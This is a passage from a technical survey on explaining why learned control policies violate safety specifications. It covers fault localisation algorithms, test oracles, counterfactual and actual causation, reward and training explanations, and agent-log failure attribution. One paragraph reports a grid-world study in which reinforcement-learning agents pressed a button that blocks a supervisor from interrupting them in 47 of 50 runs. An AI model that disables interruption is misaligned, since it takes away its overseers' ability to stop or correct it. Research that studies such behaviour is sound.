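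Their replacement, iPI, is a form of policy iteration, which means that it starts with a candidate policy and repairs it until it is safe or no repair remains:

1. Mark only the failed states as unsafe.
2. Walk through the states that the candidate policy can reach, visiting each at most once. Where an action leads to a marked state, try another. If no action is left, mark the current state too.
3. If the walk met no marked state, the candidate is safe. If the walk marked the original state, no safe policy exists. Otherwise, keep the marks and walk again.

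A single walk isn't enough, because it may rely on a state before marking it. But every inconclusive walk adds at least one mark, so a model with n states needs at most n walks. With m actions in total across all states and at most b outcomes per action, the running time grows no faster than b × m × n. iPI is as fast as TarjanSafe in the best case, when its first candidate is already safe.

### Fault counts and running times

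Jain and colleagues tested 13 tasks. Five came from earlier work on planning policies and included block-stacking and sliding-tile puzzles. Four were control problems such as CartPole, and in the other four, a truck had to avoid driving past the end of a line. For the new tasks, they trained neural networks of several sizes and kept the best-performing unsafe one, so the results don't show how common faults are in learned policies generally.

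To find failing runs, they simulated each policy and chose the random outcomes that seemed to bring the system closest to failure. This worked much better than choosing outcomes at random, although it found no failures in block-stacking. TarjanSafe then found at least one fault in 86% of the failing runs, and almost always exactly one. Any run from a safe start to a failed state has to cross from the safe region into the unsafe region, so the other 14% must either have begun in the unsafe region or be runs on which the search did not finish. The paper doesn't say how many there were of each.

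The algorithms decided almost all individual states in a fraction of a second, and the limit was 30 minutes. Jain and colleagues show the times for whole runs only in a plot, in which TarjanSafe was consistently faster than the two general planning algorithms they adapted. One of these, LRTDP, did better on the hardest proofs that a state is unsafe.

Schmalz and Jain repeated the comparison on larger versions of these tasks and added one based on the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird must circle through a field of obstacles forever. iPI decided almost all states within a second. On the older tasks, TarjanSafe was about as fast as iPI, so its exponential worst case had rarely mattered. On safe Flappy Bird states, where many paths lead through the same loops, TarjanSafe's running time grew exponentially faster than iPI's. The gap did not appear on unsafe states, which both algorithms could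 decide without following every path. The experiments measured how many states each algorithm decided over time and did not count faults.

Correcting a fault may not be enough to prevent the failure, because the policy can make another mistake on the new path. Jain and colleagues therefore ask how many decisions would have to change. A state is r-safe if some safe policy departs from the tested one at most r times on any run. The car's start at (10,2) is 1-safe. If the car brakes once at (7,3), it reaches (5,2), and from there its own policy stops it 4 units from the wall.

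Many of the bugs in the experiments were not 1-safe. This doesn't always mean that the policy is wrong in many states, because a single correction needed on every round of a loop counts as infinitely many departures. Restricting the search to one departure made it much faster at ruling out safe policies but less exact, since it can report a fault where the next state is still safe but needs two corrections.

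### Failures that no policy could avoid

A verifier reports avoidable and unavoidable violations in the same way. In *Debugging a Policy*, Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022) argue that a failure shows a bug in the policy only if a different policy would have done better. Jain and colleagues contrast a car that accelerates towards a wall with one hit by an object that no manoeuvre could have avoided. The title of a 2002 paper by Jin, Ravi and Somenzi, *Fate and Free Will in Error Traces*, suggests that this distinction is older than learned policies.

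Accepting the objection makes testing harder. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* notes that deciding whether a state is a bug is as hard as planning, and people usually train a policy because planning took too much computation. Researchers have responded with test oracles. Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, in *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, describe an oracle as a sufficient criterion for a bug, so it can confirm some bugs without recognising all of them.

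Eniser, Gros and colleagues, in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (2022), built an oracle that needs no knowledge of the best policy. They call a state a bug if the policy's probability of failing from it, P(π, s), is higher than P*(s), the lowest probability that any policy can achieve. Their oracle compares two states, s and t, where t is clearly easier, for instance because it has one obstacle fewer. If the policy fails more often from the easier state, then

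P(π, t) > P(π, s) ≥ P*(s) ≥ P*(t),

so t is a bug. The braking car shows how little this requires. Starting farther from the wall at the same speed can only make the task easier, yet the policy stops safely from (9,2) and crashes from (10,2). The crash from (10,2) was therefore avoidable, and nobody had to calculate a stopping distance to know it.

On a simulated two-lane highway, Eniser and colleagues could calculate which test states were real bugs. Their oracle confirmed an average of 553.2 of the 588.7 bugs, or 94%. On LunarLander, where a policy must land a spacecraft on its legs, a separate search showed that at least half of the failures in the test set were unavoidable, so counting every failure as a bug would have at least doubled the bug count. But the test states came from partly random action sequences, which can put the lander in a position it can't recover from and that the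 policy would never have reached by itself, so the proportion could be quite different on runs from ordinary starts.

To save time, they also tried fixing the random events in advance and checking whether another policy would have succeeded under exactly those events. This test relies on hindsight, so it could count a sensible lane change as a mistake because another car happened to enter the highway just then. In practice the difference was small. On LunarLander, 98% of the failures that the faster test flagged were also bugs by the probability definition.

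An oracle of this kind can show that a failure was avoidable, but not that it was unavoidable. For the car at (3,4), the policy does not succeed from any harder state, so the oracle returns no result. It would also return no result if it had missed a bug. Showing that a failure was avoidable is enough to confirm a bug. Locating a fault also requires proof that the next state is unsafe, so fault analysis needs algorithms such as TarjanSafe and iPI.

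### Runs with several faults, or with none

In a deterministic model, a run from a safe start to a failed state contains exactly one fault, which is the action that takes it from a safe state to an unsafe one. A state is unsafe if no policy is safe there, so every action from it leads to another unsafe state and the run can't return to a safe one.

When actions have random outcomes, a run can cross the boundary more than once. In an unsafe state, no policy is certain to avoid failure, but a run may still avoid it by luck. Suppose the car's brakes sometimes grip unusually well and reduce its speed by two units instead of one. The safe region stays the same because it depends on the worst case. After the fault at (7,3), a lucky brake at (3,4) leads to (1,2), from which the car can still stop. If the policy then accelerated at (1,2), that would be a second fault. Correcting only the later fault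 would prevent this crash, but the policy would still depend on luck at (3,4).

A run can also fail without any fault if it begins in the unsafe region. A car that starts at (2,3) will hit the wall even if it brakes at every step. No change to the policy can prevent this, so the only remedies are a different set of starts, better brakes or a different specification. The ACAS Xu collision in which a slow aircraft turned immediately and still couldn't get clear may be such a case. But the encounter in which the system turned an aircraft back into the intruder's path must contain a fault, because the aircraft would have been safe without the turn.

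The definition also ignores how a policy behaves once failure is certain. If the car had accelerated at (3,4), it would have hit the wall at speed 5 instead of 2, and fault analysis would still have reported only the decision at (7,3). Users who care about the severity of a crash need a specification that includes speed.

### Goals that require accepting risk

Suppose instead that the car's brakes can fail and leave its speed unchanged. In the worst case they fail every time, so every state in which the car is moving is in the unsafe region. The only safe policy from a standstill is to stay there, so setting off is a fault. In some of the truck tasks, attempts to slow down can also fail.

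Few people would call setting off a mistake if the brakes almost never fail and the car has somewhere to go. Jain and colleagues deliberately leave the goal out because training usually trades progress against safety, and they want a separate test of safety alone. Eniser and colleagues' probability definition is less strict because it distinguishes a remote chance of failure from a certain one. But it also compares the policy with the least risky alternative, so standing still would again be the best choice.

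Steinmetz and colleagues' framework can take the goal into account because it lets the tester choose what counts as doing better, such as reaching the goal at the lowest cost. But confirming a mistake may then require solving the original planning problem. For a task that can't be done without risk, a fault is best read as the point where the policy gave up guaranteed safety. Whether it was right to do so depends on how likely the failure was and how much the policy could gain by taking the risk.

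### The decisive error in language-model agent logs

Developers of language-model agents face a similar question when a long log of reasoning steps and tool calls ends in failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Changing either of the car's accelerations would prevent the crash, so this definition picks out the second one only if someone has already judged that the first was not a mistake. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) looks for the earliest step after which every continuation fails, which in a deterministic system is the same as a fault. Nobody can check every continuation of such a log, so people or other models usually read it and judge which step was to blame. Zhang and colleagues had three experts label 184 failures, and the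 experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. The best automatic method they tested found the right step 14.2% of the time. On the same dataset, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, reached 52.7% with a method that traces which steps used information from earlier ones. They reached 80.3% on a second benchmark of runs with deliberately inserted errors. Such scores can be misleading, because in one part of that benchmark, according to *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), always choosing the last step that contains reasoning is right 99.7% of the time. On software-engineering runs, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports 21.9% for GPT-5.5, or 48.7% if an answer within three steps counts as correct. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) replaces the reader's judgement with an experiment in which the same agent redoes a suspect step, and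 measures how the outcomes change. This shows how much the step mattered for that agent, but not whether a better agent could still have succeeded.

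## Which features of the trace caused the violation

On the counterfactual account, a feature of the run caused the violation if the violation disappears when that feature is changed and everything else stays as close as possible to what happened. Features include actions, the start state, disturbances and the length of a delay, so the cause may lie outside the policy. Whether a decision was a fault is a separate question, which depends on what the best possible policy could still have achieved.

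### But-for causes

To apply the test to a trace, an analyst treats every state and action as a variable whose value follows from earlier ones. For the car, the policy and the environment model supply the equations. An intervention overrides one or more of these equations with chosen values, and the remaining equations determine the rest of the run. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, give the usual definition. Variables X with values x are a but-for cause of a violation if

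1. X had the values x and the violation occurred,
2. there are other values x′ such that the violation does not occur after the intervention X ← x′,
3. no smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

The third condition keeps irrelevant features out of the cause. The table below shows the results of replacing the actions in the car's crash from (10,2) with coasting, one at a time, and letting the policy choose all later actions.

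| Action in the trace | Run after coasting instead | But-for cause | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| accelerate at (10, 2) | (8, 2), (5, 3), (3, 2), (2, 1), (2, 0) | yes | no |
| accelerate at (7, 3) | (4, 3), (2, 2), (1, 1), (1, 0) | yes | yes |
| brake at (3, 4) | (−1, 4): crash | no | no |
| brake at (0, 3) | (−3, 3): crash | no | no |

The first acceleration is a but-for cause of the crash because without it the car stops 2 units from the wall. It brought the car to (7,3), the one state where the policy makes a mistake, but it was not a fault because the car could still have stopped from there. A policy that coasted at (10,2) would avoid this crash, but the mistake at (7,3) would remain.

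In a deterministic model, every continuation after the fault fails, so no action after it can be a but-for cause of the violation, though an action long before it can be. In Jain and colleagues' example, the turn 27 steps before the crash is a but-for cause if another route would have avoided the wall.

The advantage of the test is that it takes less computation than fault analysis. Trying both alternatives to each of the car's four actions takes eight simulations, whereas fault analysis has to rule out every policy from (3,4).

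### Overdetermined violations

The but-for test can miss a cause when a violation is overdetermined, meaning something else would have produced it anyway. Suppose the car's policy also wrongly accelerated at (4,3) and (5,2). The failing trace stays the same because it visits neither state, but replacing the acceleration at (7,3) no longer prevents the crash. Coasting leads to (4,3) and braking leads to (5,2), and from either state the policy accelerates and crashes. Coasting at (10,2) still prevents the crash, so the test identifies the harmless first action as a cause and misses the faulty acceleration at (7,3).

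Changing two actions at once doesn't fully solve the problem, because the test then also reports the pair "accelerate at (7,3) and brake at (3,4)", even though the braking was correct.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a broader definition, the actual cause, to deal with such cases. In Halpern's later version, the second condition allows the analyst to hold some other variables W at the values w that they had in the real run:

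there are other values x′ and a set W such that the violation does not occur after X ← x′ and W ← w.

The variables in W are called the contingency. In the example, X is the second action and W is the third. If the car brakes at (7,3) and the third action stays "brake", as in the original trace, the car goes to (5,2), then (4,1), and stops at (4,0). The acceleration at (7,3) is therefore an actual cause by itself.

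In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, each throw a stone at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives first and breaks it. Her throw is not a but-for cause, because without it Billy's stone would have broken the bottle a moment later. But in the real run, Billy's stone did not hit the bottle. If that fact is held fixed and Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is an actual cause.

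The same pattern occurs in verifier output. *Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations* (Finkbeiner, Jahn and Siber, 2024) analyses a system of two components that must never use a shared resource at the same time. Each component switches between waiting and using the resource, and each use lasts exactly three time units. In the counterexample, the first component starts using the resource at time 1 and the second at time 2. Cancelling the first component's switch at time 1 doesn't prevent the violation, because its switch at time 4, which originally ended its use, now starts one while the second component is still using the resource.

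The but-for test identifies the first component's first switch as a cause only in combination with its second switch or the delay between the two switches. The actual-cause test identifies the first switch alone as a cause, because it lets the second switch lead back to waiting, as it did in the original run.

Actual causes take more computation to find. Woydt and colleagues note that checking one candidate, which requires finding a suitable intervention and proving that no smaller cause exists, is complete for the complexity class D₁ᴾ. Under the original definition, which allows contingencies with values that did not occur, the check is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, which researchers believe is harder. Their algorithm finds every actual cause of an event and was practical on random models with up to 15 true-or-false variables. A 200-step trace with one state variable and one action per step has 400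 variables.

### Marking the values that matter

Engineers who check hardware designs often receive long traces and complicated formulas, and they first need to see where the formula fails. *Explaining Counterexamples Using Causality* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 2009) describes a feature of IBM's verification tool RuleBase PE that helps them do this. The feature treats a trace as a table of true-or-false values, with one row per variable and one column per step, and puts red dots on the values that caused the first failure.

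An entry is critical if flipping it alone removes the failure. It is a cause if flipping some set of other entries that count against the formula makes it critical while the formula still fails. This follows Halpern and Pearl's original definition.

Suppose the car must always have a speed of at most 3 and a distance of at least 4. Its failing trace first violates this at (3,4), where both requirements fail. Flipping either entry to true leaves the other violation in place, so neither entry is critical. But once one entry is true, flipping the other removes the failure, so both get a dot. Under Halpern's later definition, the two values would form one joint cause, because neither can become critical while the other keeps its actual value.

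Finding the exact set of causes is NP-complete, so Beer and colleagues use an approximation that marks every real cause and sometimes a few extra entries. In theory, its running time grows linearly with the length of the trace and the size of the formula. They tested it on three formulas based on real specifications, and it marked exactly the right entries each time. The short example traces took less than a second each. For a liveness formula, a trace of 1,000 cycles took under 2 seconds and one of 5,000 cycles took 20 seconds, so the running time grew faster than linearly. A formula with nested temporal operators took 70 seconds on 1,000 cycles.

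The paper reports that users found the dots helpful, but it includes no controlled comparison. The benefit probably depends on the formula. For "never crash", the method would mark only the entry "d is at least 0" at (−2,2), which is the crash itself. It can't trace the crash back to an earlier action because it flips values in the table without running the system again. Skipping that rerun makes the method fast and independent of the verifier, but limits it to explaining why the trace violates the formula.

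### Causes that are properties of the trace

A set of marked events doesn't show how the events combined to cause the violation. Two marked actions might each have been enough, or both might have been needed. In a lasso, an event in the loop might matter once or on every round. Coenen and colleagues therefore proposed temporal causality, in which the cause is a property of the trace, such as "x eventually happens".

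Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Temporal Causality*, illustrate this with a small system that has inputs x and y and an output e. If e stands for an error, the error occurs when y is true at the first step or x is true at any step. On the trace in question, x is true at every step, y never is, and the error occurs. They compare three possible causes:

- "x is true at every step" is too narrow. If x is false only once, this property fails but the error still occurs.
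- "y is true at the first step, or x is true eventually" is too broad, because y played no part in this trace.
- "x is true eventually" is the cause. The closest trace without this property has x false at every step and y still false, and no error occurs.

When the inputs are the car's actions, the cause of the crash is the single property "accelerate at both of the first two steps". Changing either acceleration prevents the crash, but changing only later actions does not. Under the but-for test, however, the two accelerations are separate causes.

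In general, an input sequence belongs to the cause if every system trace at least as close to the actual trace as that sequence still shows the effect. If a cause exists, this condition determines it uniquely. When the actual trace is a lasso and finite automata can describe both the effect and the measure of closeness, the algorithm constructs an automaton for the cause. The amount of computation required depends heavily on how complicated the description of closeness is.

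### Choices that change the answer

Causal analysis requires choosing which alternative actions to consider. With the policy that makes three mistakes, coasting at (10,2) prevents the crash, but braking there leads through (9,1) and (7,2) to (4,3), where the policy accelerates into the wall. If braking were the only alternative allowed, the first acceleration would not be a but-for cause. Allowing too many alternatives also distorts the result. If the analysis let the car brake twice as hard as it really can, the correct braking action at (3,4) would count as a cause, since harder braking would have prevented the crash.

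The analyst also has to decide whether to let the policy react to the change or to repeat the original actions. If the car had started one unit closer to the wall, at (9,2), and the policy could react, the car would brake at (6,3) and stop 3 units from the wall. Repeating the original actions would instead take it to (6,3), (2,4) and (−1,3), so it would crash a step earlier than in the original trace.

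Letting the policy react to a change in the trace shows what this policy would have done. Fixing the actions tests only that sequence of commands, and can produce a run that the policy never would, like the spurious trace in which the car accelerated at (8,3). The contingencies in Halpern's definition are a compromise that fixes some later actions and lets the policy choose the rest. In temporal causality, the policy can react if the disturbances are the inputs and the policy is part of the system, but not if the actions are the inputs.

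The analyst must also choose what "closest" means. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) extends the philosopher David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals to traces. In its examples, one trace is closer to the original than another if its changes are a subset of the other's. For an elevator that moves up and down between two floors, a trace in which it stays at the bottom for two steps and then starts moving again as before is closer than one in which it never leaves the bottom.

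Under this measure, many traces are incomparable. For example, changing only the car's first action and changing only its second are both minimal changes, and neither is closer than the other. A measure based on speed would also distinguish between alternatives to the same action, such as by treating coasting as closer to accelerating than braking is.

With infinite traces, there may be no closest trace. Suppose x is always true in the original trace and must be false from some step onwards in the alternative. Moving that step later always gives a closer trace, so none is closest. A definition that checks only the closest traces would then accept the proposed cause automatically, because there would be none to check. The algorithm for temporal causality avoids this by requiring that, for every trace without the cause, there is one at least as close that has neither the cause nor the effect.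 The problem does not arise for traces with a fixed number of steps and finitely many possible values.

### A learned controller for the mountain car

Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, searched for actual causes in the behaviour of a neural network that controls a mountain car. Starting from rest in the valley, the car had to reach the goal before step 110, and it failed. Instead of changing single actions on the trace, they changed the network's output for whole regions of states, so a change took effect each time the car entered the region. Their method has three steps:

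1. Divide the positions and velocities into 252 cells and the possible outputs into 20 intervals. Replace the network with a table that gives one output interval per cell, and check that the car still fails.
2. Try random tables until one gets the car to the goal in simulation.
3. Move the entries of this table back towards the network's outputs, one interval at a time, and keep each move only if the car still reaches the goal.

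The method reports the entries that still differ from the network at the end as the cause, and their new values as the repair. Each trial simulates the whole run again, so later actions react to the change. The method needs an exact, deterministic model of the system.

If the second step finds no successful table, the cause may lie outside the controller. After 3,838 failures in a row, the method gives 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of all tables would succeed. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that even a tiny fraction of so many tables could be a large number.

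They found three successful tables, and the car still reached the goal after they reduced the changes in each. In the table they describe in detail, 153 of the 252 cells still differed from the network. The third step took 9,149 seconds for this table, or 4,965 with a binary search, and almost all of that time was spent on simulation.

The paper includes a proof that the reported cause is minimal, but this result seems to contradict it. A run that reaches the goal before step 110 makes at most 110 decisions and so uses at most 110 cells. At least 43 of the 153 changes therefore had no effect on the repaired run, and the car would still have reached the goal without them.

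The analysis also covers only one start state, and Lu and colleagues note that the repaired controller may fail from others. The repair changes more than half of the table, so it could also affect runs where the original network succeeded.

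## Why the policy chose the faulty action, and what the trace leaves unexplained

The car crashed because it accelerated at (7,3), where it could still have stopped. The trace doesn't explain why training produced a policy that makes this mistake. It records only the output at (7,3), which could have several causes, each needing a different remedy. For example, more training won't help if the reward favours crashing, and a better reward won't help if a camera measures the distance incorrectly.

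### Six explanations and how to test them

Suppose the car's policy is a trained network instead of a written rule. At least six explanations fit the failing trace.

| Explanation | Test | Supports it | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward favours the action | Calculate the best policy for this reward | The best policy also crashes | The best policy stops in time |
| The policy had too little training near (7,3) | Train on more episodes that pass through (7,3) | The mistake disappears | The mistake remains |
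| The policy received a wrong observation | Supply the true distance and speed | The car brakes | The car still accelerates |
| The policy learned a different goal | Separate the intended goal from whatever accompanied it in training | The car pursues the other goal | The car pursues the intended goal |
| The environment model is wrong | Repeat the actions in a controlled trial with the real car | The car stops in time | The car crashes as in the trace |
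| The specification doesn't say what its authors meant | Show the authors the run without the verdict | They find it acceptable | They call it a failure |

Several explanations can be true at once, and some tests can't tell them apart. For example, if extra training removes the mistake, the policy may have lacked practice at (7,3), or the training may have improved the accuracy of a network that estimates distance from images.

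### Reward or too little training

An unsafe action can earn a high reward. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the example of a driverless car that arrives sooner because it ignores stop signs. They note that the total reward may look acceptable even with a penalty for unsafe actions.

The same could happen to the braking car. Suppose it earns one point per unit travelled and a crash ends the episode without a penalty. From (7,3), the failing run covers 9 units and earns 9 points, while no safe run can earn more than 7. With a crash penalty of 1 point, the failing run would still earn more than any safe run. With a penalty of 10, every crash would earn less than the best safe run, so an acceleration at (7,3) would need another explanation.

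*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) gives examples of both situations, using grid worlds small enough to calculate the best policy exactly. In one, the agent can press a button that prevents a supervisor from interrupting it, and the task reward favours pressing it. Policies trained on this reward pressed the button in 47 of 50 runs. With either of two rewards derived from the specification "reach the goal and never press the button", no policy pressed it in 50 runs. Only the reward had changed, so this is good evidence that the reward caused the violation.

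In another grid world, the agent has to fetch gold, and drinking whisky on the way makes all its later actions unreliable. The best policy for the task reward avoids the whisky, but only 27 of 50 training runs produced a policy that was certain to do so. Training for more episodes removed the problem, so the cause here was too little training.

However, a mistake that survives longer training can still be a training problem. On two larger grids, where the agent had to visit coloured cells and avoid hazards, Bacchiani compared two reward functions with the same best policies. The first gave a reward only at the end of an episode that satisfied the specification. Training with it never produced a policy that satisfied the specification in 39 runs, even in checks with up to two million episodes. The second also gave intermediate rewards, and training with it succeeded in all 39 runs. Knowing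 the best policy for a reward function is therefore not enough to predict which policy training will find.

Retraining takes time, so researchers sometimes look for a quicker sign that data were scarce, such as disagreement among the networks that Le and colleagues use to judge how familiar a state is. If such networks disagreed at (7,3) but agreed at the neighbouring states, too little training would be a more plausible explanation for the faulty action. This would still be weaker evidence than retraining on those states.

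### A different goal, environment or way of choosing actions

A policy can learn a goal that coincided with the intended one during training. Suppose the car had a camera and a red sign always stood beside the wall. Stopping at the sign would have earned the same reward as stopping at the wall. If the sign were missing in the failing episode, the car might accelerate even though it could see the wall clearly. We couldn't tell this from a misjudged distance using the failing trace alone. Moving the sign away from the wall would show which one the car stops for.

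The policy may also have been right for the environment it trained in. If the training simulator's brakes reduced the speed by two units per step instead of one, accelerating at (7,3) would have been safe, because the car would have gone to (3,4), then (1,2), and stopped at (1,0). The verifier's model has weaker brakes, so the same action leads to a crash. Comparing the two models reveals the mismatch, but only measurements of the real brakes can show which model is wrong.

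A violation can also depend on how the system turns the network's output into an action. Some networks assign a probability to each action, and the system can either take the most probable one or draw one at random. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) shows that this choice can change the verdict. In a simplified version of the video game Crazy Climber, where the player climbs a wall and must avoid falling objects, one policy had a collision probability of 0 when it took the most probable action and 1 when it drew at random. The choice did not affect the results in two other games.

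This specification has no time limit, so even a small chance of a bad action can add up to certain collision over a long enough climb. The policy can therefore have a collision probability of 1 without often choosing badly. When a counterexample comes from such a policy, it's worth checking whether the network preferred the faulty action or the system sampled an improbable one.

### Two paths that satisfy the same rule

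Policies can also behave equally well for different reasons. Bacchiani illustrates this with FrozenLake, a grid world in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The specification adds a rule that if the agent ever enters an activation cell, it must later visit a reset cell:

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G (act → F reset),

where F means "eventually" and G means "always". Two paths reach the goal in eight moves and earn the same reward. One enters the activation cell and later visits the reset cell, so it obeys the rule. The other never enters the activation cell, so the rule never applies. Logicians say that the second path satisfies the rule vacuously.

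To tell the two apart, Bacchiani asks whether a path would still satisfy the specification if visiting the reset cell were impossible. The rule would then reduce to "never enter the activation cell". The path that avoids this cell still passes, and the other one fails. A policy's vacuity score is the share of its successful runs that pass this stricter test:

V = P(run satisfies the stricter formula | run satisfies the original).

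A policy that always takes the avoiding path scores 1, but its runs don't show what it would do after entering the activation cell. The runs of a policy repaired after a counterexample can leave a similar gap. If the braking car never reached speed 4 after the repair, it would satisfy "after reaching speed 4, stop before the wall" without having to stop from that speed.

The kind of reward affected which path the policies took. Bacchiani trained 50 policies with each of three rewards and compared each policy with others that satisfied the specification about as often and earned about the same task reward. Vacuity was on average 0.24 higher than in comparable policies when the reward came only at the end for satisfying the specification, and 0.17 lower when training also gave intermediate rewards. The task reward alone made no clear difference.

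This effect appeared in only one small environment. In a taxi task, every learned policy avoided the situation where the extra rule would have applied. In an office task, about half the policies satisfied the audited part of the specification vacuously, but this didn't depend on the reward.

### Did the specification influence training?

Retraining with a clause weakened or removed and comparing the policies can be a misleading test of whether the clause influenced training. Bacchiani proves this for rewards that depend only on satisfying the specification. Suppose every run that satisfies the stronger specification also satisfies the weaker one, and some policy satisfies the stronger one with certainty. That policy then earns the highest possible reward under both. If the two training runs produce different policies, the algorithm may have chosen different members of the same set of best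 policies.

In FrozenLake, for example, both paths are optimal with or without the reset rule. If a policy switched paths after the rule was removed, the switch would therefore not be evidence that the rule had mattered.

Weakening part of a specification often fails to produce a valid test. Bacchiani examined 173 published specifications containing 4,526 parts that a researcher might try to weaken. Only 631 of those parts passed a basic check for changes that would make the comparison meaningless, such as turning the whole formula into "true". Even a part that passes may not produce a valid test, because the original and weakened specifications may still share a best policy.

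A valid test needs objectives that share no best policy. Bacchiani trained 50 policies to reach the goal through the activation cell and 50 to reach it without entering that cell. Every policy learned its objective, and the two groups visited clearly different cells. The measured difference was 0.618, far above the 0.026 that random variation between training runs would explain. The method can therefore detect an influence on training, but this was an easy case because the objectives required opposite behaviour.

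The same problem affects reward tests for the braking car. If removing a term from the reward changes the action at (7,3), the term may have caused the mistake, or training may have found another equally good policy. Calculating the best policies for both rewards and repeating the training many times would help distinguish the two.

### Rules learned from many failures

A collection of failing episodes can show which conditions accompany failure. STARLA, a tool Zolfagharian and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a genetic algorithm to search for failures and then learns rules that describe the failing episodes. In tests on CartPole and a mountain-car task, it found significantly more failures than random testing did with the same number of episodes.

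To keep the number of distinct states manageable, STARLA groups states by the network's estimates of future reward. If Q(s, a) is the estimate for action a in state s, two states belong together when

⌈Q(s₁, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a)/d⌉ for every action a,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A larger d gives coarser groups. The reasoning is that states with the same estimates look the same to the policy, even if an engineer would consider them different.

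The resulting rules can help people assess when a policy is likely to fail, but a rule can be accurate without giving a cause. In the braking example, "the car reaches speed 4" is true of the failing run and none of the other eight, but reaching that speed is only a consequence of accelerating at (7,3). Finding a cause requires changing a suspected condition while keeping the others fixed.

### Shadows on the runway

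Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) took this further step in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. They studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a camera on the right wing, and a hand-written controller turns these estimates into steering commands. They tested the system in a flight simulator with the verification toolkit VerifAI. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline and had to come within 1.5 metres of it in 10 seconds, then stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

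In over 4,000 runs with random starting positions, times of day and weather, TaxiNet met the specification only 55.2% of the time, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of runs. Fremont and colleagues plotted the results against each condition and found that TaxiNet consistently did badly in the early morning, performed erratically on clear afternoons, and veered off the runway near an intersection about 1,450 metres along. They attributed the morning failures to dim light and the intersection failures to obscured runway markings.

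The afternoon failures were harder to explain because TaxiNet did very well at noon, when the light was brightest. A possible cause was the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the camera images shortly after noon and then moves across them. Clouds make the shadow much fainter. To test whether shadows caused the failures, the researchers fixed the aircraft's position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day. They ran the simulations once with shadows and once without. The afternoon fluctuations disappeared without shadows, so the shadows had caused them.

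Another experiment tested whether the network or the controller caused the failures. The researchers repeated the failing runs but gave the controller the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. Every run then met the specification, so the network's estimates caused all the failures. This is the observation test from the table, which is possible here because the system separates perception from steering.

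Retraining gave some evidence about why the estimates were wrong. The researchers used training sets the same size as the original, but deliberately varied the positions, weather and lighting.

| Network | Met the specification | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly varied images | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on more evenly spread images | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with more images from the start of the runway and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

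With varied images, performance became consistent throughout the day under every type of cloud. The amount of data and the training settings were unchanged, which suggests the original images hadn't covered enough lighting conditions.

Too few training images of the intersection may partly explain the problem there, but adding more did not solve it. With the network trained on more of these images, the aircraft rarely left the runway at the intersection but still typically strayed several metres from the centreline, and performance on the rest of the runway got worse. In a separate experiment, the researchers continued training the network that had an 82% success rate, using extra intersection images, and its success rate fell to 73%.

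### Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can also examine which parts of a network contribute to its decisions. In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2025) studied a taxi-driving policy that must deliver passengers before running out of fuel. They used a model checker to collect the states relevant to completing one or two jobs. For each pair of neurons, they calculated how strongly the activations correlated across these states. They ranked the neurons with PageRank, which gives a high score to a neuron that correlates strongly with other high-scoring neurons.

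For two jobs, the most important inputs were the passenger's destination and the number of jobs completed. To check this, Gross and Spieker cut the connections from these inputs and verified the policy again. The probability of completing both jobs fell from 1 to 0.25, as one would expect if the taxi chose among the four possible destinations at random. For one job, cutting the connections from the three top-ranked inputs reduced the probability from 1 to 0.

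This second verification shows that the policy depends on these inputs, which the correlations alone could not show. It doesn't show that they are the most important ones, because the experiments didn't test whether cutting others would have had as large an effect. The ranking for one job also used only 12 states.

The ranking also depended on the state. In states where the choice of action mattered most, according to the network's estimates, the top inputs were the destination and whether a passenger was on board. In the other states, they were the destination and the taxi's east–west position. A ranking for a whole policy may therefore be of little use in explaining one failing state.

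This analysis covered only successful behaviour. To investigate the braking car's fault, researchers could compare the network's activity at (7,3), where it wrongly accelerates, with its activity at (8,3), where it brakes. They could then change the parts that differ and see whether the car brakes at (7,3) too.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain a violation in readable prose, but the explanation is difficult to check. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, used a model checker to find the actions that led directly to violations by a cleaning robot. They gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of the task and each failure, and asked it what had gone wrong and which action would have been better. They then made the policy take the suggested actions and verified it again. For comparison, they tried the policy's own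 second choice in the same states.

| Violation | Original policy | Language model's suggestion | Policy's second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs out of energy | 0.603 | 0.406 | 0.660 |
| Charges at the wrong time | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Changes rooms wrongly | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Stays idle wrongly | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

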